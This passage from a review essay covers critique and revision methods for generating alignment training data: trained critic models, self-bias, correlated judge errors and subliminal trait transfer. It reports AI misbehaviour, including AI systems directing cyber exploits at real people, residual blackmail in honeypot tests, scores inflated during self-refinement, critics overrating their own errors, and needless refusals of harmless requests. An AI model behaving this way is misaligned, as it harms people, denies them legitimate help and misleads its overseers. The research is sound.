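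These numbers come from single training runs. The rewritten sets also contained about four times as much distinct text, since the models trained without rewrites saw the same ten billion tokens repeatedly. Almeida and colleagues argue that the extra variety would have helped both sources equally, but rewriting a page with almost no content four times doesn't add much variety.

Almeida and colleagues found that good text gains most from rewriting, whereas under the break-even formula revision helps most when drafts are bad. The results differ because the rewriters were allowed to change different things. Almeida and colleagues wanted the same information in a clearer form, which can't make an uninformative page informative. Epifano asked for new content, so a bad answer could be fixed as long as the rewriter could supply the right one. A developer who rewrites alignment data can usually change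 the content too, but this helps only with faults the rewriter has the knowledge to correct.

### Filtering after the rewrite

In practice, developers combine the two methods. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) modified the difficult-advice pipeline to train adapters, small sets of extra weights that a provider can attach to a model and strengthen or weaken. Claude Opus 5 drafted each prompt and answered it, and a new instance used this answer only to find faults in the prompt. After rewriting the prompt, Claude wrote a fresh response with a section of the constitution in view, and another instance rewrote that response. Claude then scored each conversation, and the researchers kept only conversations that scored at least 9 out of 10 for agreement with the constitution and 8 for realism.

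Of 4,000 planned conversations, 1,960 were kept. Most of the losses had little to do with poor values. Claude declined to draft about 10% of the prompts, and other conversations named a particular AI product or repeated a stock phrase. For example, a third of the system prompts began with "Deployment context:". A simple program can catch faults like these, and rewriting with the same model is unlikely to remove them because the model tends to produce them.

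Lowet and Kurzeja also ran nearly the same pipeline on a second reference document, an invented handbook on careful work with chapters on subjects such as thoroughness and mistakes but nothing about ethics. Adapters trained on the handbook text made Qwen3.5-4B easier to jailbreak (trick into giving harmful help), while adapters trained on the constitution text made it harder, even though neither set of text contained any jailbreaks. In multi-turn attacks, the constitution adapters raised the share of successful defences by about 15 points, and subtracting the effect of the handbook adapters doubled the gain. But the share of harmless requests the model refused also rose by 10 to 18 points in two tests of excessive caution.

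The handbook comparison helps to rule out one version of the extra-computation explanation, because carefully drafting, rewriting and scoring a text does not make a model safer if the text has nothing to do with values. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rewrite from the effect of the constitution, since both sets of text were rewritten. Fictional stories also made up almost nine tenths of the training text.

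Kutasov and colleagues used a similar sequence for synthetic documents about Claude's constitution that resemble ordinary web pages. A new instance of Claude lists the problems with each document and then writes an improved version, and a scoring step removes any documents that still conflict with the constitution. The rewriting prompt allows Claude to copy a document unchanged if it is already good, so revision should spoil fewer good drafts.

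### Beyond the test scenarios

A model that scores low on honeypots may still behave badly elsewhere. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes on behalf of an Anthropic research team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. By then, Anthropic had been applying the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

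Kutasov and colleagues report such a case. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the synthetic honeypots, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the training data. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on documents about the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and that this difference persisted in Opus 4.5.

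Epifano's results have a similar limitation. A 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues, which Epifano cites, found that mixing in harmless data can remove misalignment on the standard questions, but prompts that resemble the original training data still trigger it. Epifano did not test for this, so some of correction's apparent advantage could come from misbehaviour that the 56 questions no longer detect.

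In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 designed training methods and data to reduce ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Public benchmarks already measure these problems, so a developer could see when a fix had failed to carry over. But if nobody has yet described a kind of misbehaviour, the developer has no criterion for filtering or rewriting it, and has to hope that training on other principles covers it.

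## When does a trained critique model help?

Lee and colleagues found that strong models could make nearly all the changes they were told to make, but rarely identified what to change on their own. An obvious remedy is to train a critique model, or critic, to find the faults.

### Three ways to train a critic

The simplest way to train a critique model is to collect good critiques and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Saunders and colleagues used critiques written by people. More recent studies use critiques from a stronger model, or from a model that has seen the right answer. A developer who knows which responses are good can instead use reinforcement learning and reward the critic when it judges a response correctly. Another option is to have a generator revise the response using the critique, and reward the critic if the revision is good.

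Suppose a draft recommends that the power-grid architect raise the threshold to 25%, and the critic calls the draft poor because 25% is too cautious. The verdict is right, but the real fault is that the draft gives a number when the generator doesn't know the grid's spare capacity. This critique would earn the full reward for a correct verdict. But a generator that followed it might recommend 40%, so the critique would earn nothing if the reward were for good revisions.

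Rewarding revisions takes more compute, because each critique needs at least one revision before it can be scored. The reward is also noisier, because a generator may fix the response despite a useless critique or revise it badly after a good one.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI tried another kind of reward, based on people's ratings of critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code written by ChatGPT. A rater may not notice a serious bug that a critique missed, so the researchers paid contractors to insert bugs. A contractor added a subtle bug to a ChatGPT answer, described it as if reporting it in a code review, and checked that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractor then rated several critiques of the altered code. A preference model trained to predict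 these ratings supplied the reward.

Raters can see at once whether a critique found the inserted bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because raters agree less when they have no known bug to look for.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers came from the pool of contractors who produced ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with ChatGPT's naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

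CriticGPT also invented more bugs than the reviewers did. A longer critique is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to include a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable by generating 28 candidate critiques per answer and choosing the one with the highest preference-model score plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. With a larger bonus, the chosen critiques contained more real bugs and more invented ones. The researchers didn't know which setting would be best for training a model. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions caught about as many bugs as the model alone and contained fewer invented ones.

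When a developer uses critiques to revise responses, an invented fault can do more damage than a missed one, because it may lead the reviser to spoil a good draft rather than just leave a flawed one unchanged.

CriticGPT was also useful outside programming. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" responses. The comparison somewhat overstates CriticGPT's usefulness, because the 24% covers only responses it had picked out, and reading a critique can make a minor fault seem serious.

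### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on about 10,000 critiques of mathematics solutions. A larger model wrote the critiques, and the researchers kept only those with the correct verdict. On competition problems, the share of correct verdicts rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of solutions that were correct after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. Many critiques reached the correct verdict through flawed reasoning, and their advice was often vague or just restated the problem.

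Even the improvement in verdicts is less impressive than it looks, because only about 14% of the original solutions were right. A critic that called every solution wrong would have been correct about 86% of the time.

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked how often a correct verdict comes with a wrong explanation. In their method, Mirror-Critique, a 7-billion-parameter model sees a problem, an attempted solution and the reference solution, then writes a critique that must not mention the reference. The researchers kept only critiques with the correct verdict. In two samples of 30, human checkers judged the content accurate in 80% and 77% of critiques, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave slightly higher figures. About one critique in five was therefore inaccurate even though the model had seen the reference solution. With samples this small, the true error rate could be anywhere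 from about 10% to 40%.

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned critics on this data and then rewarded them for correct verdicts. When about 75% of the solutions in the training data were wrong, the critic quickly learned to answer "False" to almost everything. Using equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this.

The finished critics were used to weight votes. For each problem, a generator wrote 16 solutions, the critic judged each one 16 times, and solutions with more favourable verdicts counted for more. Accuracy rose from 55.7% with an ordinary majority vote to 58.2% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 61.8% to 63.0% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These are small gains for 256 critiques per problem. The critic was more useful for deciding when to give no answer. With one point added for each right answer and one subtracted for each wrong answer, the smaller model's average score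 rose from 11 to 33 out of 100. Because only the verdicts count here, a wrong explanation does little harm, but a reviser would have to act on it.

### Rewarding better revisions

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared training a critique model by imitation with rewarding it for good revisions, using programming problems. They had Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, write critiques using the results of running each program. They then fine-tuned it on those critiques with the results removed, so that it would learn to criticise a program without running it.

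In the reinforcement learning stage, the critic wrote several critiques of each program, and a fixed copy of the original model revised the program using each one. A critique earned a reward if the revised program passed every test. Training reinforced critiques that earned more reward than the others for the same program.

On a set of hard competition problems, 7.9% of the drafts were correct. The repair rates below are the published figures divided by the number of wrong drafts, and the spoiling rates are the published figures divided by the number of correct drafts. The verdict score, out of 100, measures how well the critic separates passing programs from failing ones.

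| Critic | Verdict score | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.2 | 2.5% | 23% | 8.4% |
| Trained by imitation | 68.6 | 3.8% | 38% | 8.4% |
| Then rewarded for revisions | 69.1 | 5.1% | 11% | 11.8% |

Imitation training accounted for nearly all the improvement in verdicts but did not improve the revised programs. The reward for revisions improved the programs but did little for the verdicts. It raised the break-even point for revision from about 10% to 32%. The final critic helped as much without test results as the untrained critic did with them.

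After five rounds, 16.2% of the programs were correct. The critic also helped GPT-4o, a stronger generator, raising its success rate from 20.6% to 25.5% over five rounds. With its own critiques, GPT-4o stayed at 20.6%. But the trained critic helped mostly on these hard problems. On a set of easier ones, GPT-4o improved by only 0.3 points, and on a third set, the untrained critic helped it more than the trained one did.

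Tang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct verdicts raised the share of correct solutions after revision from 15.0% to 18.5%, so this reward can somewhat improve the content of critiques. A further stage that also rewarded successful revisions of wrong solutions raised the share to 21.2%, though some of this gain may come from longer training. When the base model had already been trained in reasoning, the further stage added 1.2 points on one problem set and nothing on two others.

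Rewarding a critic only for the revisions that follow its critiques can also produce a poor critic. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Critique-RL* with Qwen2.5-3B on school mathematics. When the critic earned a point for every right answer after revision, it became too cautious. Its critiques led to fewer right answers being changed to wrong ones, but hardly any more wrong answers being corrected. When it earned a full point for correcting a wrong answer and only 0.2 for preserving a right one, it became too aggressive and put more right answers at risk.

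The break-even formula helps to explain the aggressive critic. Let p again be the share of good drafts, a the repair rate and b the spoiling rate. If the critic can't tell good drafts from bad ones, recommending a change to all of them increases its expected reward whenever

p < a / (a + 0.2b)

With a at 30% and b at 10%, this limit is about 94%, well above the true break-even point of 75%. If 85% of the answers are good, the critic gets more reward for recommending changes, even though those changes make the answers worse on average.

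Xi and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards only correct verdicts. The second rewards correct answers after revision, with a smaller role for verdicts and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage critic. They report a gain of 9.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on the kinds of task it was trained on and 5.7% on others. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found similar results for critics of web-page code. Using the two rewards in stages worked better than using either alone or mixing them from the start.

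### Training one model to solve and revise

A separate critic may be unnecessary if the generator can learn to revise. *ThinkTwice* (Jiao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) alternates between two training steps. In the first, the model solves a batch of mathematics problems. In the second, it receives one of its own solutions to each problem, with a general instruction to review and improve it. The instruction doesn't reveal whether the solution is right. Both steps reward only a correct final answer, and nobody supplies or scores a critique.

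The researchers measured the chance that at least one of four solutions is right, averaged over five sets of problems. For Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning reached 62.2% before revision and 67.4% after it, while the combined training reached 65.6% before and 71.9% after. Revision mostly corrected errors early in training and mostly preserved right answers later, as the rate at which it made right answers wrong fell almost to zero. The combined training took only 3% longer for the same number of steps.

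Much of the improvement was in the first attempt. The untrained model gained 8.1 points from revising, while the model with combined training gained 6.3, probably because the untrained model's first attempts had more errors to fix. But when Jiao and colleagues gave every model the same drafts, the model with combined training revised them best, so it had learned to revise better as well as to write better drafts.

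### Following unfamiliar principles

All these rewards depend on an answer key or a set of tests, which advice on an ethical dilemma doesn't have. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the answer key with a judge that compares responses against written principles. It trains five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to do what Reflect does through prompting.

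The model receives a list of principles with the user's prompt and does everything in one pass. It writes a draft, briefly assesses it, and chooses KEEP or REVISE. If it chooses REVISE, it also writes a critique and a new response. In one printed example, the model flatly refuses in its draft to help with separatist activities. In its critique, it approves of the refusal but notes that the draft offers no lawful alternative, so it suggests community forums and educational campaigns in the revision.

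The models first learned this format by imitation. Each wrote its own drafts, and GPT-4.1, a larger model, wrote the assessments, decisions, critiques and revisions. Each example used 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125, so that the model would learn to apply whatever principles it was given. The researchers discarded some KEEP examples so that two thirds of the remaining examples contained a revision.

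Reinforcement learning followed. For each response, a judge compared the model's revision with its own draft, and the draft with a response from a frozen copy of the original model. The second comparison took points away for deliberately bad drafts, which the model could otherwise have written to make an ordinary revision win. Each comparison added a point for a win and subtracted up to a point for a loss, and winning both added two more. The total also depended on format, length and how the final response ranked against others to the same prompt.

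This scheme gives the model little reason to choose KEEP. If the two comparisons and the bonus had equal weight, a draft that beat the original model's response would score one point if kept and four if successfully revised. A failed revision would lose at most that one point, so revising would have the higher expected score whenever its chance of success was above 25%. The trained models chose REVISE for more than 90% of test prompts. Many of these prompts were adversarial, so a high rate may have been appropriate, but the option to keep a good draft does little to protect a model that almost always revises.

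Claude Opus 4.8 judged the results on 16 principles that the models had not seen in training. It preferred the trained models' responses to those of the original models, which had the same principles in their prompts, in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. These are the win rates against the original models using prompted Reflect:

| Model | All prompts | Prompts where both revised |
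|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 66.8% | 55.0% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 84.5% | 58.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.2% | 64.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 86.9% | 82.9% |

For the two Olmo models, most of the advantage came from revising more often, and when both methods revised, the remaining difference could be due to chance. Mistral and Tulu had evidently learned to revise better. The trained models' final responses were also about twice as long on average, which can sway a judge. When the trained model's response was no longer than the other, Mistral and Tulu still won about three quarters of the time, but Olmo 3 7B won only 45% of the time.

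Bell and colleagues checked the judge against 162 human annotators. In the comparisons with prompted Reflect, the judge agreed with the human majority only 61% of the time on the unseen principles, and less often on medical and financial questions. The annotators didn't agree much with one another either. Their majority still preferred the trained model in 75% of these comparisons, so it is more certain that the trained model did better than how much better it did.

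Four of the five trained models also violated the unseen principles significantly less often than prompted Reflect, and Tulu's violation rate fell by 5.4 percentage points. In medicine, only Tulu improved significantly. In finance, Tulu and Mistral improved by about one point each, while Qwen got very slightly worse.

### Can the model be its own judge?

A strong judge could simply be passing on its own idea of a good response. To test this, Bell and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning for Tulu with its original version, from before any of this training, as the judge:

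| Version of Tulu | Win rate against prompting with principles | Win rate against prompted Reflect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1's examples only | 78.2% | 64.4% |
| Examples, then its original version as judge | 89.2% | 79.7% |
| Examples, then a stronger judge | 94.7% | 86.9% |

When Tulu judged its own responses, it improved about two thirds as much as it did with the stronger judge. This is good evidence that a model can judge how well a response follows written principles reliably enough to improve its own responses. Tulu didn't improve entirely by itself, though, because GPT-4.1 had written the examples it started from. The researchers tested this on only one model, and their baselines don't include a model trained with the same judge to write a better response directly. In mathematics, much of the improvement from combined training was in first attempts, so the same could be true here.

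### Teachers and answer keys

In mathematics and programming, most of the gains came from reinforcement learning with known answers or tests rather than from a stronger teacher model. Imitating good critiques did little to improve revisions in the experiments by Tang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues. It did little for voting either, since the critics that Yang and colleagues trained by imitation alone scored 55.5% and 62.2%, about the same as a majority vote. Xie and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues used no stronger model. Their results show that a model can learn a lot about criticism or revision from finding out which attempts succeeded, but someone still has to supply that information during training.

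Deliberately inserted faults might provide a partial answer key for judging conduct. A person could take good advice to the power-grid architect, delete the question about the earlier outage or add a manipulative sentence, and train a critic to find the change. None of these studies tried this. It would probably work best for omissions and obvious lapses, because the critic would train only on the kinds of manipulation that people had thought to insert.

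So far, the evidence about values comes almost entirely from Reflect-Reasoning. Its principles include being friendly, respecting human rights and presenting information clearly, and a judge can check many of them by reading the response. The experiments don't show whether training helps a critic find a plausible false claim or a subtle attempt to manipulate the user. The trained models seem to have learned to apply principles rather than to hold better ones. When Bell and colleagues gave Tulu harmful requests without any principles, 7.5% succeeded, the same as before training.

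## Why does critique sometimes fail to improve the data?

A critique improves a response only when the critic finds something the generator got wrong. If the same model does both jobs, it may miss errors for the same reason it made them. Scores can then rise from round to round while the text gets no better, or gets worse. Some faults also can't be found by reading one response at a time, however good the critic is.

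### Approving one's own mistakes

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had six models translate sentences into English from languages with relatively little training text, such as Yoruba and Igbo. Each model listed the errors in its translation and revised it, for up to ten rounds. The researchers kept a revision only if the model itself scored it higher. Scores ran from −25 to 0, with one point off for a minor error and five for a major one. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the model's score minus the true score, averaged over its translations.

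One Yoruba sentence says that some mice used to be diabetic but no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described healthy rats developing diabetes, and both GPT-4 and a human annotator scored it −11. Over two revisions, GPT-4 changed "he added" to "he elaborated" and adjusted some other wording, but left this error in place. The annotator scored the result −11 again, while GPT-4 gave it 0, a perfect score.

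In a sample that the annotator scored, ten rounds of revision raised self-bias from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4 and from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, without measurably improving the translations.

Some of this growth would occur even if the judge did not prefer its own work. If a judge makes random errors, keeping only the revisions it scores higher also selects for ones it has overrated. Best-of-N has the same problem. When Llama 2 7B chose the best of its own translations, self-bias rose from 8.8 points with one sample to 20.9 with 32, because a larger set gives the judge more chances to overrate a translation.

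Xu and colleagues found that outside feedback helped. They used a separate model that had access to a correct translation. Its feedback gave the reviser the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correction. GPT-4 then corrected its error about the mice, and all three models tested this way improved. As in Lee and colleagues' experiment, the models could fix errors that they had failed to detect. However, this method is hard to apply to ethical advice, where developers have no equivalent of a reference translation.

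### Preference or poor judgement?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested a simpler explanation for why models seem to favour their own work, namely that judges guess when a question is too hard for them. They took cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a competing one and measured how often the judge still preferred its own. Then they replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured again.

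On a test of general helpfulness, Qwen2.5 3B preferred its own worse answer 41% of the time, but it preferred other models' worse answers slightly more often. Qwen2.5 32B preferred its own worse answer only 22% of the time, and about half of those errors were specific to its own answers. The larger model judged better overall, but a larger share of its errors came from favouring its own answers. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, about half of the results lost statistical significance. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, also found no strong evidence that leading models judged responses from their own model family more leniently.

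*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. The "blind spot" is the share of correct answers lost when the error moves from the user's message to the model's own response. It averaged 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training. At that rate, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors recovers from only 28% of the same errors when they appear to be its own.

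Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data, which rarely shows an assistant correcting itself. Training on 5,306 examples of correction reduced the blind spot by 76%, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. Constitutional AI's training examples don't show corrections either.

But Tsui had planted those errors. When models saw their own naturally occurring errors presented as the user's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So a model usually misses its own error because it can't recognise the error, and disguising who wrote the text won't help much.

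Many pipelines give the draft to a fresh instance of the model, as Kutasov and colleagues did, but there is little direct evidence that this improves the review. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A fresh session found 27% of the errors, and a single review in the original session found 28%. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms, but its overall advantage was not statistically significant after Song excluded a run with unverifiable records. The fresh session did clearly better than a second review in the original session, so a developer who wants two reviews should probably start a new session for the second.

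### Other models make the same mistakes

Using a critic from another company avoids favouritism, but the critic may have learned the same misconceptions as the model it critiques. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered roughly 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

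A second critic is less useful than it seems when it tends to miss the same bad drafts as the first. Suppose each of two critics misses 20% of bad drafts. If their errors are independent, only 4% of bad drafts get past both. But if the second critic misses 60% of the drafts the first one missed, 12% get past both.

Voting can also fail when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. If their errors were independent, fifteen models that were each right 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote.

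Judges also favor models that resemble them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate.

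Goel and colleagues also found that a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's labels when the two models differed more. Both results suggest choosing a critic by measuring how much its errors overlap with the generator's. Measuring this requires responses with trusted human verdicts, but the set can be much smaller than the training data.

### Scores that rise while the text does not improve

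Reward hacking usually happens during training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed that it can also happen while a model revises text, with no change to the model.

One experiment started with 23 college application essays written by people. One model acted as both judge and author. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on a fixed rubric and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Human annotators with a background in the humanities used the same rubric to score each version without seeing the others.

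With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, such as depth and style, the human scores levelled off after one revision or eventually declined.

GPT-3.5 could judge the essays more accurately than this. When a separate copy of the model saw each essay without the conversation that produced it, its scores stayed close to the human annotators' scores. The gap between judge and human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem, and the human annotators judged that its essays did improve in the later rounds.

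A simple safeguard is to have a judge compare the first and last versions without seeing anything in between, though this won't catch every case. In Xu and colleagues' translation experiment, the models saw only the previous round and still overrated their revisions.

Replacing the judge with a program doesn't remove the problem either. In an earlier study by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, reported in *SpecBench* (2026), AI agents repeatedly optimised code against an easy-to-compute automatic measure. In 73.8% of runs on one benchmark and 46.8% on another, the measure improved but performance on the real task did not.

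### When no new information enters

These failures raise the question of whether a model can teach itself anything at all. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, answer with a limit on what one round of training can add:

I(X; Z′) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z)

X is what the developer wants the model to learn, such as which responses to each prompt are good. Z and Z′ are the model before and after the round. S is an outside signal, such as test results or human verdicts. I(X; Z) is the mutual information between X and Z, the average number of bits by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X. I(X; S | Z) is the average further reduction from also knowing S.

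The proof starts from the fact that training computes Z′ from Z, S and random choices independent of X. Processing can't create information, so I(X; Z′) is at most I(X; Z, S), the information about X in the old model and the signal together. By the chain rule for mutual information, this equals I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z). A closed loop has no S, so the second term is zero and the model can only keep or lose information about X.

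Suppose a model has no information about whether the power grid has enough spare capacity for a 25% threshold, and both possibilities are equally likely. Drafting and critique can't reduce this one bit of uncertainty. An engineer's report that is right 90% of the time would remove about 0.53 bits of it.

Li, Sun and Deng count frozen judges and fixed written principles as outside signals, but the verdicts of a frozen copy of the starting model contain no information that the starting model lacked. They can help prevent losses in later rounds but can't raise the total above its starting point. A constitution can raise the total if it gives the model new information about what the developer wants.

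Li, Sun and Deng illustrate a closed loop with a judge they trained to decide whether responses met a user's requirements. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, and they repeatedly trained it on its own previous output. They give no figures, but report that it accepted fewer responses after every round and eventually rejected nearly everything, although the responses hadn't changed and each critique looked plausible by itself.

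The inequality is consistent with this result but doesn't predict it, since a judge that lost information could equally have become too lenient. The practical remedy is to test the judge on the same responses after every round and compare its verdicts with human ones. Otherwise, a judge that drifts towards rejection would send more and more good drafts for revision.

A judge trained on an outside signal can also learn the wrong thing. Li, Sun and Deng trained another judge on correct solutions from Gemini, which tended to be long, and incorrect ones from another model, which were terse. The judge's reward kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test set stopped improving. It had learned to recognise length and style, although it still appeared to check the mathematics in its written reasoning. Accuracy began to rise again once the researchers balanced the sources.

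Random errors do less damage than consistent ones. Li, Sun and Deng had a judge score 1,000 responses 16 times each, and for only 24% of them did it give the same verdict on every requirement all 16 times. Training with this judge still worked well, presumably because errors in different directions cancelled out. A judge that always makes the same mistake would look more reliable on this test but could be worse for training.

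### Knowledge that drafts do not express

Models do improve by training on their own selected responses, although the information argument seems to rule this out. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) explain this as "sharpening" in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. A model may contain knowledge that rarely appears in its drafts, and training can make that knowledge easier to access without adding new knowledge.

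Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over sixty wrong answers, at 1% each. A developer who samples many drafts and keeps the most common answer will almost always get the right one. Fine-tuning on those answers could raise accuracy from 40% to nearly 100%, with no outside signal.

A model can easily calculate the probability of a given long response, but finding the most probable one can be extremely hard. Huang, Block and colleagues therefore use the model's own probability as a simple verifier. Across seven models and six tasks, they drew 50 responses per prompt and kept the most probable. This often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely next word at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected responses also improved the models they tried.

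The cost depends on how often the model already produces its most probable response. Huang, Block and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

C = average over prompts of 1 / π(y* | x)

Here π(y* | x) is the probability that the model gives its most likely response y* to prompt x. If that probability is 1% for every prompt, C is 100. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and looks up their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to C, so sharpening can't bring out a response that the model would almost never write.

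Favoring the most probable answer also makes confident errors worse. If a common misconception has 40% probability and the right answer is one of sixty others with 1% each, this lowers accuracy from 1% to nearly zero. For advice to the power-grid architect, the most probable response may only be the most conventional one.

Sharpening shows that the inequality limits how much information a model can hold, but not how well it performs. A model can lose information and still perform better. This may have happened in Song and colleagues' repeated rounds, where the models improved on single attempts but lost some rare solutions. A developer can therefore expect a closed loop to help when the model can already identify better answers than it usually writes, but the benefit will run out.

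### Traits that no single response reveals

A model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes Cloud and colleagues' main experiment, in which a "teacher" model told to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student came to prefer owls too, although it never saw the instruction.

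Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the teacher and student starting from the same weights (shared initialisation). They proved that, under suitable conditions, training such a student on the teacher's output moves it towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. They found no transfer between models initialised independently.

Blank and colleagues propose that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a teacher model's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes everything the model writes, including numbers. In their account, a student with the same internals can best imitate those numbers by learning the same shift, so it also picks up the preference for cats. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher while it was writing, the effect almost disappeared.

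Shared initialisation now looks like a condition for strong transfer rather than for any transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the two models had in common, mostly using small models with 160 million parameters. They counted how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every control student, and by how much:

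| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

Reading responses one at a time can't catch the trait because the evidence is in the data set as a whole. Tang, Anand and Paulo generated new sequences by drawing numbers at random, matching only how often the biased teacher used each one. An unbiased model could have written any one of these sequences, but together they still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models.

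Detecting a biased model from one sequence is like detecting a loaded die from one roll. If an unbiased model begins 1% of its sequences with a certain number and a biased one begins 1.2% with it, a judge can learn almost nothing from a single sequence about which model wrote it. Across 100,000 sequences, the expected counts are 1,000 and 1,200, and the difference is obvious. But to find it, the developer needs clean data for comparison and has to know what to count.

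Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, tried such a comparison on filtered text. They converted the responses into numerical representations of their meaning, subtracted those of clean responses, and looked for the topic closest to the difference. This identified the hidden topic with a score of 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Testing the trained student is another option, but the tests must be broad. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes gains a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait.

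It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small adapter. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in 13% with no system prompt, close to the original 9%. Tang, Anand and Paulo did get transfer when they trained all the weights, though in a very small model.

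Alignment pipelines often meet the condition for strong trait transfer, because the same model writes the data and learns from it. A model has no new trait to pass to an exact copy of itself, so the risk arises when the generator has had training or instructions that the student lacks, as when developers remove the generator's system prompt before fine-tuning. A generator from another model family should transmit less, but its errors will also differ from the student's, which could help or hurt.

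### Revising too much

A critic told to find fault will often find some, even in a good response. If the instructions mention only harm, the easiest way to satisfy them is to say less. This is partly why helpfulness scores fell with each revision in Bai and colleagues' work. If each round turned 5% of the remaining helpful answers into needless refusals, and later rounds never reversed this, 18.5% of the original helpful answers would be lost after four rounds.

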